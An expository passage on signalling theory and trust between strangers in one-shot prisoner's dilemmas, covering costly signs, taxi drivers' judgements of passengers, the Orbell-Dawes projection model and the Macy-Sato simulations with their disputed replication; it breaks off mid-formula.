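Signalling theory, the part of game theory that deals with such problems, defines "hard to fake" in terms of costs, which include effort, the risk of punishment and anything else a person gives up to show the sign. In the example, the sign is worth 0.72 to a cooperator and 2.0 to a defector. It separates the two types if showing it costs a cooperator less than 0.72 per meeting and a defector more than 2.0, because then only cooperators gain by showing it.

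To keep defectors out, a sign has to cost them more than it costs cooperators. Suppose a cap trader could buy a badge of honesty, at a cost of 1 for everyone. Cooperators would stop buying it, because it is worth only 0.72 to them, while defectors would keep buying it as long as anyone trusted it. Any single price high enough to keep defectors out would drive cooperators away first. If the badge costs cooperators 0.7, it has to cost defectors nearly three times as much.

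A sign can be reliable without burdening honest people, though. Biologists long discussed burdensome signs in terms of the handicap principle, the proposal that a peacock's tail is a believable sign of quality because it is a burden. Later models showed that a sign stays honest because of the burden that faking it would place on a cheat, and that honest individuals can bear no burden. A display of real sympathy might be such a sign, if people who feel sympathy show it without effort.

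A sign with the same price for everyone can work if honest people have more to gain from trust than cheats do. This is possible when people meet again. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, model a relationship that continues until one partner abuses the other's trust. A trustworthy partner expects a further round with probability δ after each round, and so expects to earn R / (1 − δ) in total. In the notation of the caps example, a sign with cost c separates the types if

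R / (1 − δ) − E > c > T − E.

With δ = 0.8, the left-hand side is 25 − 3 = 22 and the right-hand side is 5, so any cost between 5 and 22 satisfies the condition. If the two meet only once, δ is zero and the left-hand side falls to 2, so no cost satisfies it. Strangers are therefore limited to signs that cost a cheat more than they cost an honest person.

Game theorists distinguish three kinds of outcome. In the first, a separating equilibrium, cooperators show the sign and defectors don't, so anyone who sees it knows whom to trust. In the second, a pooling equilibrium, both types do the same thing, so the sign carries no information and an observer can rely only on the base rate, the share of cooperators in the population. Everyone may show the sign because it is easy to show, or no one may bother because people trust strangers anyway.

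The third outcome lies between the other two and is probably the most common. Some defectors are better actors than others, so faking the sign takes them less effort. Suppose this effort is spread evenly among defectors from 0 to 8, on a scale where the sign is worth 2 to each of them. The average defector would need an effort of 4, twice what he would gain, but a quarter of defectors need less than 2, so they fake it. The sign is still somewhat reliable, because cooperators make up 80 percent of the people who show it. But the share of defectors who fake it is close to the 28 percent at which defectors do as well as cooperators.

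Laboratory experiments give the theory partial support. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe one by Bolle and Kaehler (2007) in which people could send a gift to a partner before the partner decided whether to trust them. Only honest players could afford the gift. Theory predicts that they will send gifts when honesty is rare, and that nobody will when honesty is common enough for people to trust without proof. The results came close to both predictions.

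Przepiorka and Diekmann ran experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. They expected that the chance to send a costly sign would increase trust, at least where people had reason to be wary. It did not, and under some conditions it reduced trust. They attribute this to the many players who behaved honestly despite a financial reason to cheat, which made the problem the sign was meant to solve smaller than the model assumed. Their model also implies that when most people are trustworthy, the group as a whole does better without the sign, because honest people spend more on it than it saves.

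### Taxi drivers in Belfast and New York

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to everyday trust in *Trust in Signs* (2001). They pointed out that a person deciding whom to trust must judge both whether the other person has the qualities that make people trustworthy in the situation, such as honesty, and whether the signs of those qualities are genuine.

Gambetta and the sociologist Heather Hamill then looked for this reasoning among taxi drivers, who often have only seconds to solve both problems. A New York driver may meet more than twenty new passengers in a working day, and a few of the people who hail taxis are robbers. In Belfast, drivers also feared sectarian attacks. Gambetta and Hamill interviewed 45 drivers in Belfast and 63 in New York, and also spoke to customers. In their illustrative payoffs, a ride is worth 2 to a genuine customer and 4 to a villain,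 so the villain again has more to gain from looking trustworthy.

Möllering (2006), who reviewed the resulting book, reports that drivers' preferences included older passengers over younger ones, women over men, people on their own over groups, and people who phoned for a taxi over those who hailed one in the street. Most of these traits fit the cost condition well. A woman of sixty looks like one without any effort, and a young robber would find the look very hard to copy. Gambetta and Hamill had also expected drivers to ignore signs that anyone can put on, such as a smile or a necklace with a cross. According to Möllering, they concluded that drivers did regard signs as more reliable if they were difficult to fake.

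Some signs are informative only to people who know the place. Möllering reports that on a Saturday night in Belfast, drivers were suspicious of sober passengers. Drivers also combined signs, which makes faking harder. If imitating one sign reduces a villain's payoff by 0.8, imitating three might reduce it by 2.4. But honest people are also less likely to show all three signs. If each sign is present in 90 percent of honest people, and the signs are independent, only about 73 percent will show all three.

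Hard-to-fake signs don't help honest people who lack them. Taxi drivers preferred white passengers to black ones, so an honest young black man in New York may have trouble getting a taxi. The black writer Lawrence Otis Graham used to wave a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get drivers to stop. A robber could buy the same newspaper, so it proves little, but once a driver has stopped, a passenger can give him better evidence. Honest people may therefore have to use the same easily faked signs as fakers. A prejudice against a group can also last a long time, because drivers who refuse all its members never find out how many would have been good customers.

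Möllering doubts that signalling theory explains what the drivers were doing. The signs they relied on were only partly sorting, even in combination, and many drivers spoke of gut feelings. In his view, trust begins where prediction ends, and the interesting question is how drivers manage to take people on despite inconclusive signs. He may be right about how drivers experience the decision, but signalling theory allows for inconclusive signs. With the illustrative payoffs, a driver gains 3 from a good passenger and loses 3 to a bad one, so he gains on average by stopping for anyone who is more likely to be good than bad, and a partly sorting sign can be enough for him to judge that.

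A more serious limitation, which Gambetta and Hamill largely acknowledge, is that interviews cannot control what a driver sees and so are not a proper test. The researchers also could not trace people arrested for attacking drivers, so much of what they learnt about violent impostors came from drivers and newspapers. They could therefore describe which signs drivers trusted and why, but they had no hit rates or false acceptance rates to show whether that trust was justified.

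### Cheaper fakes

The cost condition describes the defectors who exist at a given time. Manson and colleagues object that if a sign is costly only for defectors, selection will favour any mutation that lets a defector produce it at as low a cost as a cooperator does. Suppose faking warmth costs an ordinary defector 2.5 per meeting, so he doesn't try. A mutant who can fake it for 0.5 ends up 1.25 better off than by staying out, compared with 0.66 for a cooperator and −0.25 for an ordinary defector. His advantage is greater the more reliable the sign was before he appeared. His descendants spread at the expense of both other types, and the sign stops separating cooperators from defectors.

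People can also learn to fake a sign by practising, without waiting for a mutation. Those with a talent for faking are the most likely to take up fraud, so a display that most people cannot fake may still give little protection against those who try.

The objection does not prove that the mutation will occur, or that it would have no drawbacks. If an emotion produces both the display and the generosity, a person who could switch the display on and off might lose something else that the emotion provides, though nobody has shown what. Observers can also start relying on a different sign. Manson and colleagues cite modelling work in which guilt, even combined with accurate prediction, could not keep out unconditional defectors in one-shot games. But they also note that an arms race between deceivers and sceptical observers could produce frequent cooperation with rare exploitation. The objection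 is therefore strong against the claim that a particular display permanently guarantees honesty, but much weaker against the claim that some displays are reliable enough to be worth reading at any given time.

The smile is a good test of how hard such displays are to fake. A smile of real pleasure, which psychologists call a Duchenne smile, creases the skin around the eyes as well as lifting the corners of the mouth. Many people, not only trained actors, can produce these creases on request, although psychologists long thought that few could. If few could, the smile would be the kind of sign that the Frank-Hirshleifer model needs. This evidence weakens the claim that defectors can't control the muscles around their eyes, but it doesn't settle whether a posed smile would fool Rose, because looking sincere in a posed photograph is easier than smiling at the right moment in a conversation.

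An experiment by Reed and colleagues, which Manson and colleagues describe, raises a different doubt. People who smiled more while promising to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma were more likely to cooperate than people who displayed contempt, whether or not the smiles were Duchenne smiles. Smiling went with cooperation, as the model predicts, but the part of the smile that is supposed to be hard to fake does not seem to have mattered. Defectors can easily fake an ordinary smile. If such smiles were still informative, the most likely reasons are that few defectors in the laboratory bothered to smile, or that contempt was the informative expression and defectors failed to hide it. In the first case, smiles would stop being informative once defectors had a strong enough reason to fake them. In the second, observers would do better to watch for contempt.

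## What can a detector do about fakers that a projector cannot?

A false smile cannot fool a projector, because he ignores smiles. Bill assumed that Rose was as honest as he was and hardly looked at her, so nothing she displayed could have changed his mind. A projector is protected from cheats if they project too, because they then expect other people to cheat, so they stay away.

### Willing cooperators and wary defectors

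In the 1991 model by Orbell and Dawes, projection makes cooperators more willing to play than defectors. To see what this does to payoffs, let c be the probability that a cooperator is willing to play and d the probability that a defector is. A game needs two willing players, so two cooperators play with probability c², a cooperator and a defector with probability cd, and two defectors with probability d². A cooperator's average gain over staying out is

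x·c²·(R − E) − (1 − x)·c·d·(E − S),

and a defector's is

x·c·d·(T − E) − (1 − x)·d²·(E − P).

Suppose half of all strangers are cooperators, c is 0.9 and d is 0.2. With the payoffs from the caps example, cooperators gain 0.54 per meeting and defectors gain 0.43, even though nobody has recognised anyone as a cooperator or a defector. A defector earns far more from each game he joins, about 3.9 above the exit payoff compared with 1.1 for a cooperator. But he plays in only 11 of every 100 meetings, while a cooperator plays in about 50, mostly with other cooperators.

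Cooperators come out ahead only under certain boundary conditions. Doubling both c and d multiplies both gains by four, so what matters is the ratio between them. For the caps payoffs, the ratio has to be at least this large:

| Share of cooperators (x) | Cooperators gain over exit if c/d is above | Cooperators beat defectors if c/d is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
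| 0.50 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

In the example, cooperators are 4.5 times as willing to play as defectors, which is enough for them to come out ahead when half of all strangers are cooperators. If defectors were willing to play a quarter of the time instead of a fifth, defectors would do better. When only one stranger in ten is a cooperator, cooperators have to be about sixteen times as willing as defectors, which is hard to imagine. This may be why Orbell and Dawes thought that some other mechanism had to get cooperation started.

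### Do cooperators really play more often?

There is good reason to expect the opposite. Cooperators need more confidence in their partners than defectors do, because they have less to gain from an honest partner and more to lose to a cheat. In the caps example, cooperators need a 0.6 probability that a partner is honest, while defectors need only one sixth. If both types had the same expectations, cooperators would be the first to leave.

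*Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, published in 1984, presented a forerunner of the projection model. It assumed that all players want to earn as much as possible and predicted that if players were allowed to leave a group, cooperators would do so more often than defectors. But in the experiments, cooperators left no more often than defectors did.

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, then compared people who could choose whether to enter particular prisoner's dilemmas with people who had no choice. Freedom to choose raised the subjects' total earnings and improved the position of those who intended to cooperate relative to those who intended to defect. Total earnings can rise because mutual cooperation creates more wealth than any other outcome. In the caps example, a pair earns 10 together if both cooperate,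 8 if one cheats the other, 6 if they stay apart and 4 if both cheat.

Orbell and Dawes found that the cooperators did better because they were more willing to play, not because they recognised defectors and avoided them.

The gender experiment by Orbell and colleagues, which compared the same two versions of the game, shows how researchers can study this. For each partner, even one they were sure would opt out, subjects wrote down a choice and marked on an 11-point scale how likely the partner was to cooperate. The researchers therefore had a record of each subject's intentions, expectations and willingness to play.

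Subjects who could opt out chose to play in roughly 60 to 70 percent of their encounters. They tended to look each partner over carefully before deciding, and Orbell and colleagues remark that those who played with some partners and not others must have been telling them apart somehow. People who gain from projection may therefore be trying detection too, without much success.

### How far one's own intentions are evidence

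The Bayesian case for projection is that a person who knows little about others can reasonably treat their own character as a sample of one. Suppose Bill has no idea what share of strangers are cooperators and considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. He is a cooperator, which is more likely in a population with many cooperators. By Bayes' rule, he should put the chance that the next stranger is a cooperator at two thirds. A defector who starts out equally ignorant should put it at one third.

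Adriani and Sonderegger (2013), in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Consensus Effect*, give the general formula. Take what a person believes about the share of cooperators before considering their own type, and let m be the mean of that belief and v its variance. After considering it, a cooperator expects a share of

m + v/m,

and a defector expects

m − v/(1 − m).

In Bill's case m is 1/2 and v is 1/12. The two expectations differ more when people are less certain about the population, and would be equal if everyone knew the true share. Adriani and Sonderegger cite experiments by Engelmann and Strobel in which subjects stopped projecting once they learnt how the others in their group behaved. This suggests that people use themselves as evidence mainly when they lack better information about others.

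With the caps payoffs, this reasoning does not keep defectors out. Bill's expectation of two thirds is just above the 0.6 he needs, so he plays. The defector's expectation of one third is well above the one sixth he needs, so the defector plays too. To separate the types, projection would have to push their expectations at least 0.43 apart, but the gap here is only 0.33.

Stronger prior beliefs may not be enough to keep defectors from playing either. If 90 percent of people are cooperators in half of all towns and 10 percent are in the other half, and nobody knows which kind of town they are in, a defector would put the chance of meeting a cooperator at 18 percent. He should still play if everyone else was willing to. The Bayesian argument therefore justifies cooperators' optimism better than it justifies defectors' refusal to play. Defectors who stay away must be exaggerating how much others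 resemble them, or have some other reason for caution.

Critics of the model soon asked how rational players would behave. In *What Should Rational Cognitive Misers Do?* (McLean, Orbell and Dawes, 1991), Iain McLean agrees with the original paper's conclusions but disputes its reasoning and its model. Orbell and Dawes reply that players do not respond as he assumes.

The difficulty is smaller if only one of the two players can cheat. In the game that Adriani and Sonderegger study, a buyer decides whether to deal with a seller, who then delivers or cheats. A dishonest seller costs honest and dishonest buyers the same amount, so both need to be equally confident that the seller is honest before they deal, and the honest buyer is more likely to be that confident. People are sometimes buyers and sometimes sellers. Honest people lose by never cheating as sellers, but may make up for it by accepting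 more good deals as buyers.

In one of their numerical examples, a buyer gets 80 from an honest seller, nothing from a cheat and 22 by staying out. A seller gains an extra 10 by cheating. Buyers receive a crude report, good or bad, on how honest the population is, and a good report is more likely when more people are honest. Honest buyers end up buying regardless of the report, while dishonest ones buy only if it is good. The population can then settle at about 76 percent honest.

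This happens only if there are enough honest people at the start. According to the formula for relative success, honest people do worse than dishonest ones when their share is below about 42 percent, and they then decline until none are left. Orbell and Dawes's "initial kick" therefore has to be about 42 percent in this example.

### When defectors stop staying away

In the original example, a defector who declines four games out of five gains 0.43 per meeting. If he started to accept every game while the other defectors stayed cautious, he would gain 2.15. He wouldn't need to fake any signs of trustworthiness, because the cooperators aren't looking for them. If defectors imitate success, others will start accepting every game too.

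Once all defectors are always willing to play, cooperators lose 0.54 per meeting and defectors gain 1.75. When every defector has learnt to fake the sign that detectors rely on, detectors' hit rate and false acceptance rate are both 0.9, and the result is exactly the same. In both cases, cooperators agree to play with nine out of ten strangers, whether or not those strangers are honest.

What separates the two kinds of cooperator is what they can do next. Nothing about the partner enters a projector's decision, so the only thing that Bill and others like him can adjust is how willing they are to play at all. If every cooperator is willing with probability w, and defectors always are, a cooperator's average gain is

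w² − 1.5w.

This is negative for every positive w up to 1. Cooperators lose 0.50 if they always play, 0.54 if they play nine times in ten, 0.50 if they play half the time and 0.14 if they play one time in ten. Playing less often does not help much because, like trusting a sign less, it eliminates honest exchanges faster than dishonest ones. Cooperators can avoid a loss only by never playing, which ends cooperation.

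If more than 60 percent of strangers were cooperators, cooperators would gain by playing with everybody. But defectors would gain even more, so the share of cooperators would fall.

### What a detector can change

Rose can look for a second sign. Suppose she notices that most cooperators, say 90 percent, check the spelling of her address, but only 20 percent of fakers do, because they lose nothing if the parcel goes astray. She and the other cooperators now accept only people who both mention the stain and check the address.

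If the two signs are independent within each type, the hit rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the false acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Cooperators turn away more honest strangers than before, but also far more cheats. As a result, cooperators go from losing 0.54 per meeting to gaining 0.39, and defectors go from gaining 1.75 to losing 0.05.

They would do better still to ignore the stain. It no longer distinguishes honest people from fakers, so requiring it only excludes the occasional honest person who doesn't mention one. Relying on the address alone gives a hit rate of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.2, so cooperators would gain 0.51 and defectors would break even. To make the most of a new sign, a detector has to notice that it works and that the old one no longer does.

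None of this is possible unless some difference between the types remains. If the second sign still passes 90 percent of cooperators, it must pass fewer than 49 percent of fakers for using both signs to beat staying out, and fewer than about 32 percent for cooperators to overtake defectors. If fakers could copy everything Rose can observe, any rule she tried would accept both types equally often, and, like Bill, she could choose only how often to play.

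Detectors also need feedback. When the parcel arrives, Rose finds out whether the trader was honest, but to learn from this she has to remember how that trader behaved on the train. She doesn't find out whether the people she refused were honest.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports experiments in which people played for the same payoffs as in the caps example, but without this kind of feedback. They saw their total score after the fifth game and after the last, but not how any particular partner had treated them. When they could pick their partners, they tended to pick people who had never cooperated in the opening games over people who often had. Judges who do this are reading the signs backwards and would do better to choose at random. Without feedback on individual games, the players had little chance of discovering their mistake, and the experiments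 do not show whether feedback would have corrected it.

Finally, learning is worthwhile only if there are enough cooperators. Even with both signs, cooperators gain from playing only if they make up more than about 29 percent of the population, and they go on losing to fakers until they find the second sign. If finding it takes 100 meetings and half of all strangers are cooperators, each cooperator loses 54 in that time and recovers it over the next 140 meetings or so. If only 35 percent are cooperators, each loses about 119 and needs about 1,100 meetings to recover it, by which time the fakers may have learnt to check addresses too.

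Macy and Skvoretz ran simulations partly to test whether agents that start with no information about what any sign means can get through this period of losses.

### Can a projector learn from experience?

Projectors could keep count of how often people cheat them. Suppose Bill again begins by considering every share of cooperators equally likely, and then finds out what n other people are like, k of whom are cooperators. Taking his own type into account, he should expect the next person to be a cooperator with probability

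(k + 2) / (n + 3).

A defector who has seen the same people should expect it with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 3).

The two estimates differ by 1/(n + 3), which is a third with no experience, a tenth after seven people and a fiftieth after 47. As both types learn, their estimates approach the true share and each other. Cooperators played more often than defectors because their estimates differed, so experience removes the advantage that projection gave cooperators. A detector's experience has no such effect, because it is about how one partner differs from another.

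Adriani and Sonderegger find something similar in their model. As people obtain finer information about the population, the range of payoffs at which honest and dishonest people can coexist shrinks. Honest people also lose some of their advantage as they become more common, because dishonest people see more evidence that trusting is worthwhile and begin to take the good deals that only honest people used to take.

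People gain experience at different rates, though. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Heuristic Trust* that people who trust find out whether they were right, while suspicious people tend to stay suspicious because nothing proves them wrong. Among projectors, this would help cooperators for a while, because defectors who avoid interacting never learn how many people they could have cheated. Once some of them do interact, they will find out quickly, and the protection will end.

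Joachim Krueger's theory of social projection gives projection a larger role. Orbell and Dawes take a player's intention to cooperate as given and ask what the player will expect of others. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* uses projection to explain why people cooperate at all, by treating the decision as inductive reasoning. Suppose a player thinks her partner will make the same choice as she does with probability q. With the caps payoffs, she expects 5q if she cooperates and 2q + 8(1 − q) if she defects, so cooperating looks better when q is above 8/11, or about 0.73. If the payoff for cheating a cooperator were 6 instead of 8, a q above 0.67 would be enough. The theory therefore predicts that cooperation will vary with the payoffs, and according to the paper it does.

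Game theorists would object that her choice has no effect on her partner's, so whatever he has decided, she earns more by defecting. Even if they are right about how she should reason, the theory can still describe how people actually do. But under this theory, a cheated cooperator has no better recourse than in Orbell and Dawes's model. As she learns from fakers that others often don't choose as she does, q falls, and once it is below 0.73 she has a reason to defect against everyone, including honest people.

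A more promising idea is to project only onto similar people. Krueger and colleagues report that people do this to some extent, projecting more strongly onto those who resemble them or belong to their group, and that they also trust members of their group more. Krueger and colleagues defend projection as a rule of thumb that does better than chance, because most people are similar to most other people most of the time.

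Once resemblance affects the decision, however, the decision depends partly on the partner. Resemblance is then a sign like any other, with a hit rate and a false acceptance rate, and its usefulness depends on whether it is related to honesty. Suppose Bill and other cooperators deal only with people who share their taste in caps, and half of all strangers do, cooperators and defectors alike. They lose 0.25 per meeting, half of what they would lose by playing with everyone, but only because they play half as often. If taste in caps were related to honesty, they would gain from using it until cheats bought the same caps.

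Whether this is detection depends on how Bill responds after people in blue caps have cheated him. If he keeps trusting people who look like him, he has no way to correct the sign he relies on. If he stops counting blue caps in a stranger's favour and looks for some other likeness that has gone with honest dealing, he is doing what Rose does, with similarity only as his starting point.

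## Can simulated agents learn which signs to trust?

Rose looked for a second sign because she already knew that honest strangers and cheats differ in visible ways. Macy and Skvoretz simulated a population in which nobody starts with this knowledge. Their agents play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an exit option. The agents' rules are random at first, so an observer can't use a sign to predict whether a partner will cooperate.

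### How a sign gets its meaning

Macy defines a rule as the smallest instruction that affects behaviour, linking a set of conditions to an action. Examples are "If a stranger mentions a stain, trade with him", "Mention the stain on your own cap" and "Post the cap". Agents follow their rules without working out the consequences, but the consequences determine which rules last. A successful rule may spread through the population or become a stronger habit in the individual.

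A sign's meaning then depends on which rules happen to occur together. If honest agents mention stains and cheats don't, agents benefit from trading with those who mention them, which rewards honest agents for doing so. If half of each type mention stains, the mention doesn't help agents tell the two types apart. According to Macy, agents in the simulation had to coordinate on what their cues meant in order to cooperate, and whether they benefited from following a convention depended on whether a local consensus about the signs emerged.

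In a small group, a sign can become useful by chance. Suppose a neighbourhood has five cooperators and five defectors, and each mentions stains with a probability of one half. There is about a 3.5 percent chance that at least four cooperators and at most one defector will mention them. With ten possible signs, the chance that at least one works this well is about 30 percent. Anyone there who relies on that sign has a hit rate of at least 0.8 and a false acceptance rate of at most 0.2, as Rose had before the fakers arrived. In a single population of 500 cooperators and 500 defectors, such a gap would almost never arise by chance.

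Macy and Skvoretz found that norms for trusting strangers emerged in exchanges between neighbours and then spread to outsiders through weak ties, which are occasional contacts with people beyond one's own circle. Under some conditions, cooperation between strangers evolved this way without any formal or informal social controls.

A sign is harder to protect once it spreads beyond the neighbourhood where it began. An outsider who adopts it gains the trust of everyone who already relies on it, which in the earlier example was worth 2.0 to a defector and only 0.72 to a cooperator. So the contacts that bring the sign to cooperators elsewhere also bring it to defectors, who have more reason to adopt it. Macy and Skvoretz set out to explain how trust could recover from strategies that feign trustworthiness, and found that the outcome depends decisively on the exit payoff and the embeddedness of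 interaction.

### The exit payoff and the neighbourhood

The table below uses the caps example to show why the exit payoff matters so much. Half of all strangers are cooperators, cooperators have a hit rate of 0.9, and only the exit payoff changes. The last column gives the highest false acceptance rate at which cooperators still do better than both defectors and people who stay out.

| Exit payoff (E) | Cooperator should play if p is above | Defector should play if p is above | Cooperators come out ahead while f is below |
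|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

When the payoff for refusing an offer (the exit payoff) is no higher than the payoff for mutual defection, a defector loses nothing by accepting every offer. If the exit payoff is somewhat higher, defectors do worse by playing each other than by refusing, and cooperators can tolerate slightly more mistakes. Once it exceeds about 3.5, though, an honest exchange yields so little more than refusing that cooperators can tolerate few mistakes. A population that is still learning makes many, so a high exit payoff may end trade between strangers before anyone has learnt which signs to trust.

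Embeddedness is the degree to which exchanges take place within a lasting network of relationships. An agent who draws partners at random from a neighbourhood of ten has a 90 percent chance of meeting a particular neighbour again within the next 20 games, compared with about 2 percent in a population of 1,000. An agent that cheats makes its neighbours less willing to play or cooperate, and in a small neighbourhood it soon meets them again. This makes cheating less rewarding, even if no agent foresees it.

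A neighbourhood can also be too closed. If its members never deal with outsiders, they have no use for signs, because they already know one another. Macy studied this problem with the sociologist Yoshimichi Sato.

### How often agents need to meet strangers

In *Trust, cooperation, and market formation in the U.S. and Japan*, Macy and Sato (2002) tried to explain a finding by the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi. In surveys and experiments, Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do, despite Japan's reputation for a collectivist culture that encourages trust. Macy and Sato suspected that the reason was mobility, because Americans change neighbourhoods, jobs and social circles more often and so get more practice with strangers.

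Macy and Sato's simulation has 1,000 agents, divided into neighbourhoods. In each round an agent looks for a partner either in its own neighbourhood or in a market open to everyone. The neighbourhood is safer if its members have learnt to cooperate, but it offers fewer partners, so the agent is less likely to find one who has exactly what it wants. They call this loss the opportunity cost, O. *A Replication That Failed* (Will and Hegselmann, 2008) lists the model's payoffs. If both partners cooperate, each gets 0.7 − O. An agent that cheats a cooperator gets 1 − O, and the cooperator gets −0.5. If both defect, each gets −0.2, as does an agent that refuses to play.

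When everyone trades in the market, O is zero, and a cooperator should play with anyone who is more than 25 percent likely to cooperate, compared with 60 percent in the caps example. Being cheated leaves the cooperator only 0.3 worse off than staying out, while an honest exchange leaves him 0.9 better off. A defector never has a reason to refuse, because his worst outcome, mutual defection, has the same payoff as exit. Cooperators therefore lose little by trusting the wrong stranger, but the exit option doesn't keep defectors away.

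Agents can decide whom to trust in two ways. Parochial agents trust anyone who is not a newcomer. The others trust any partner who signals trustworthiness. Each agent also has a probability of cooperating, which is the same for neighbours and strangers. Macy and Sato made it the same because they wanted trustworthiness to be a trait of character that others could learn to detect.

Agents learn partly by imitating more successful neighbours and partly from their own payoffs. For the second kind of learning, Macy and Sato used a standard rule called the Bush-Mosteller model. Let P be the probability of an action, π the payoff it has just earned, and l the learning rate, between 0 and 1. After a positive payoff the new probability is

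P + l·π·(1 − P),

and after a negative payoff it is

P + l·π·P.

With l = 1, if an agent has a 50 percent chance of cooperating and earns 0.7 by doing so, its chance of cooperating in the next round rises to 85 percent. If it earns −0.5 instead, the chance falls to 25 percent.

Macy and Sato found that trust depended on how often agents moved. At low mobility, agents trusted only their neighbours and avoided the market. At moderate mobility, they learnt to read telltale signs, which let them take better opportunities elsewhere. At very high mobility, trust collapsed because so few agents were trustworthy that telling them apart was not worth the effort.

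Macy and Sato compare neighbourhoods to classrooms, and simple arithmetic helps to explain why. If one agent in 100 moves in each round, an agent that stays at home for 1,000 rounds meets about ten newcomers, which gives it little practice in reading strangers' signs. If one in five moves, it meets about 200, and most of its partners are still neighbours who have learnt to cooperate. If everyone moves in every round, all partners are strangers, so agents get plenty of practice. But they find few honest partners, because no neighbourhood lasts long enough for its members to develop habits of honesty.

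### Noise without fakers

In this model, the more firmly an agent is committed to honesty or dishonesty, the less likely its signal is to mislead. An agent that cooperates about half the time sends a signal no more reliable than a coin toss.

Macy and Sato's original description did not make clear whether a cheat could send a false signal on purpose. They wrote that agents give the "appropriate" signal, and Will and Hegselmann pointed out that a dishonest agent might find a signal of honesty appropriate. Will and Hegselmann were still "fairly sure" that agents could not mimic signals, because Macy and Sato had proposed future work in which agents might learn to fake them. Macy and Sato (2008) confirmed this reading in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, saying they should have written "corresponding" instead of "appropriate". Defectors in the model cannot mimic cooperators, so no arms race between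 deception and detection can take place.

So the model tests whether agents can learn which signs to trust when the signs are noisy, but not when they are faked. It also assumes that a consistent cheat sends the most reliable signal of dishonesty, which makes it the easiest defector to recognise. With fakers one would expect the opposite, because a person who cheats at every opportunity gains the most from looking honest and gets the most practice at it.

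The difference also matters after agents have learnt. An agent of fixed character that sends a misleading signal one time in ten will still do so when everybody relies on signals, whereas faking increases as others come to trust a sign. Macy and Sato answer that the imperfect signals stand for all the reasons people who rely on signs are vulnerable, which they did not model separately. This is a fair simplification for a study of mobility, but it leaves out how trust encourages faking, which is the hardest part of the problem for a detector.

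### The failed replication

Will and Hegselmann rebuilt the model from its published description because Macy and Sato had drawn a striking warning from it. If Americans became too mobile, the high level of trust in the United States might collapse. The description did not settle every detail, so Will and Hegselmann had to fill some gaps themselves, such as whether parochial newcomers trust their new neighbours. (They found that they came a little closer to the original results by assuming that newcomers do not.)

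Their version reproduced the benefit of moderate mobility. But it did not reproduce the breakdown of trust in strangers that the warning was based on, even when they set mobility to its maximum.

Will and Hegselmann also doubted whether agents in the model learn to cooperate in any meaningful sense. When an agent that defects 99 percent of the time defects against another defector, both earn −0.2, and the learning rule cuts the agent's probability of defecting by a fifth, to about 79 percent. After three such rounds in a row, it falls to about 51 percent. They found it implausible that mutual defection should make an agent so much more willing to cooperate, since cooperating with a defector would leave it worse off still. They argued that the rule guarantees substantial cooperation from the start and so cannot show how a population comes to cooperate.

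Macy and Sato answered that the agent will probably have a different partner in the next round, who may cooperate. It may also imitate a successful neighbour who defects. They added that people, too, try something new after a bad experience, as decades of research on learning have shown. Finally, they argued that the learning rule could not by itself explain why trust differed between levels of mobility, since the rule was the same at every level. This last argument defends the comparison between more and less mobile societies, which was the purpose of the model. It doesn't show whether honest behaviour can establish itself among determined cheats, because cheats who follow this rule soon change their behaviour.

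Macy and Sato were surprisingly positive about the failed replication. Their theory was that Japan has less trust because it has less mobility, and a model in which more mobility always helps supports that theory better than their own model did. They conceded that the harmful effect had appeared only at the upper limit of mobility, and that with other settings neither the helpful nor the harmful effect always occurred. In their view, such simulations are only "existence proofs", which show that mobility could explain the difference under certain conditions. In *Remark on a Reply*, published in the same journal issue, Will and Hegselmann (2008) pointed out that the rise and fall of trust had been the central claim of the original study, and that Macy and Sato had not explained why it could not be replicated.

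The explanation was in the original source code. Oliver Will used the code to build a second replication, which came close to the original results, and published it in *Resolving a Replication That Failed* (2009). The code contained an assumption that the published description did not mention and that Will thought was most probably unintended. Agents who had just moved did not adjust their propensity to enter the market until they had spent a full round in their new neighbourhood. When Will removed this delay, mobility no longer affected trust in strangers. He also remarked on how sensitive the model was to small changes in the way agents learn.

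The delay meant that the more often agents moved, the less often they learnt from their experience of the market. Macy and Sato therefore tried Will's corrected version with slower learning. When they lowered the learning rate from 1, the maximum, to 0.5, trust in strangers nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, then declined. This reproduced both the rise and the decline in the original finding, but the decline began at a much lower level of mobility than before.

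In their explanation, agents who learn quickly start cooperating with their neighbours before they have learnt to judge strangers. They then do so well in the neighbourhood that they leave the market and never learn that skill. Slower learners are still trying out the market when the skill becomes useful. This is plausible, and people rarely change their habits as drastically after one bad deal as the original agents did. But with the delay removed, the same model produces no effect of mobility at one learning rate and a rise and fall at another. There is still good reason to think that agents can learn to read noisy signs if they meet strangers often enough, but the dispute makes it hard to rely on any particular figure for how often that is.

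### Learning which signs matter

Agents in Macy and Sato's model decide whether to rely on signs at all, but they don't have to learn which of many signs are informative. Agents in Janssen's *Evolution of cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) do. Each displays several signs, which Janssen calls symbols, and others must learn which ones predict whether a partner can be trusted. Agents can withdraw from any game.

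Janssen (2006), in *Evolution of Cooperation when Feedback to Reputation Scores is Voluntary*, sets out the learning rule in an adapted version of the same model. An agent multiplies each of its partner's signs, x₁, x₂ and so on, by a weight and adds up the results:

M = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The constant w₀ starts out negative, so an agent tends to distrust a partner who shows no signs at all. The probability that the agent trusts its partner enough to play is

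Pr = 1 / (1 + e^(−M)),

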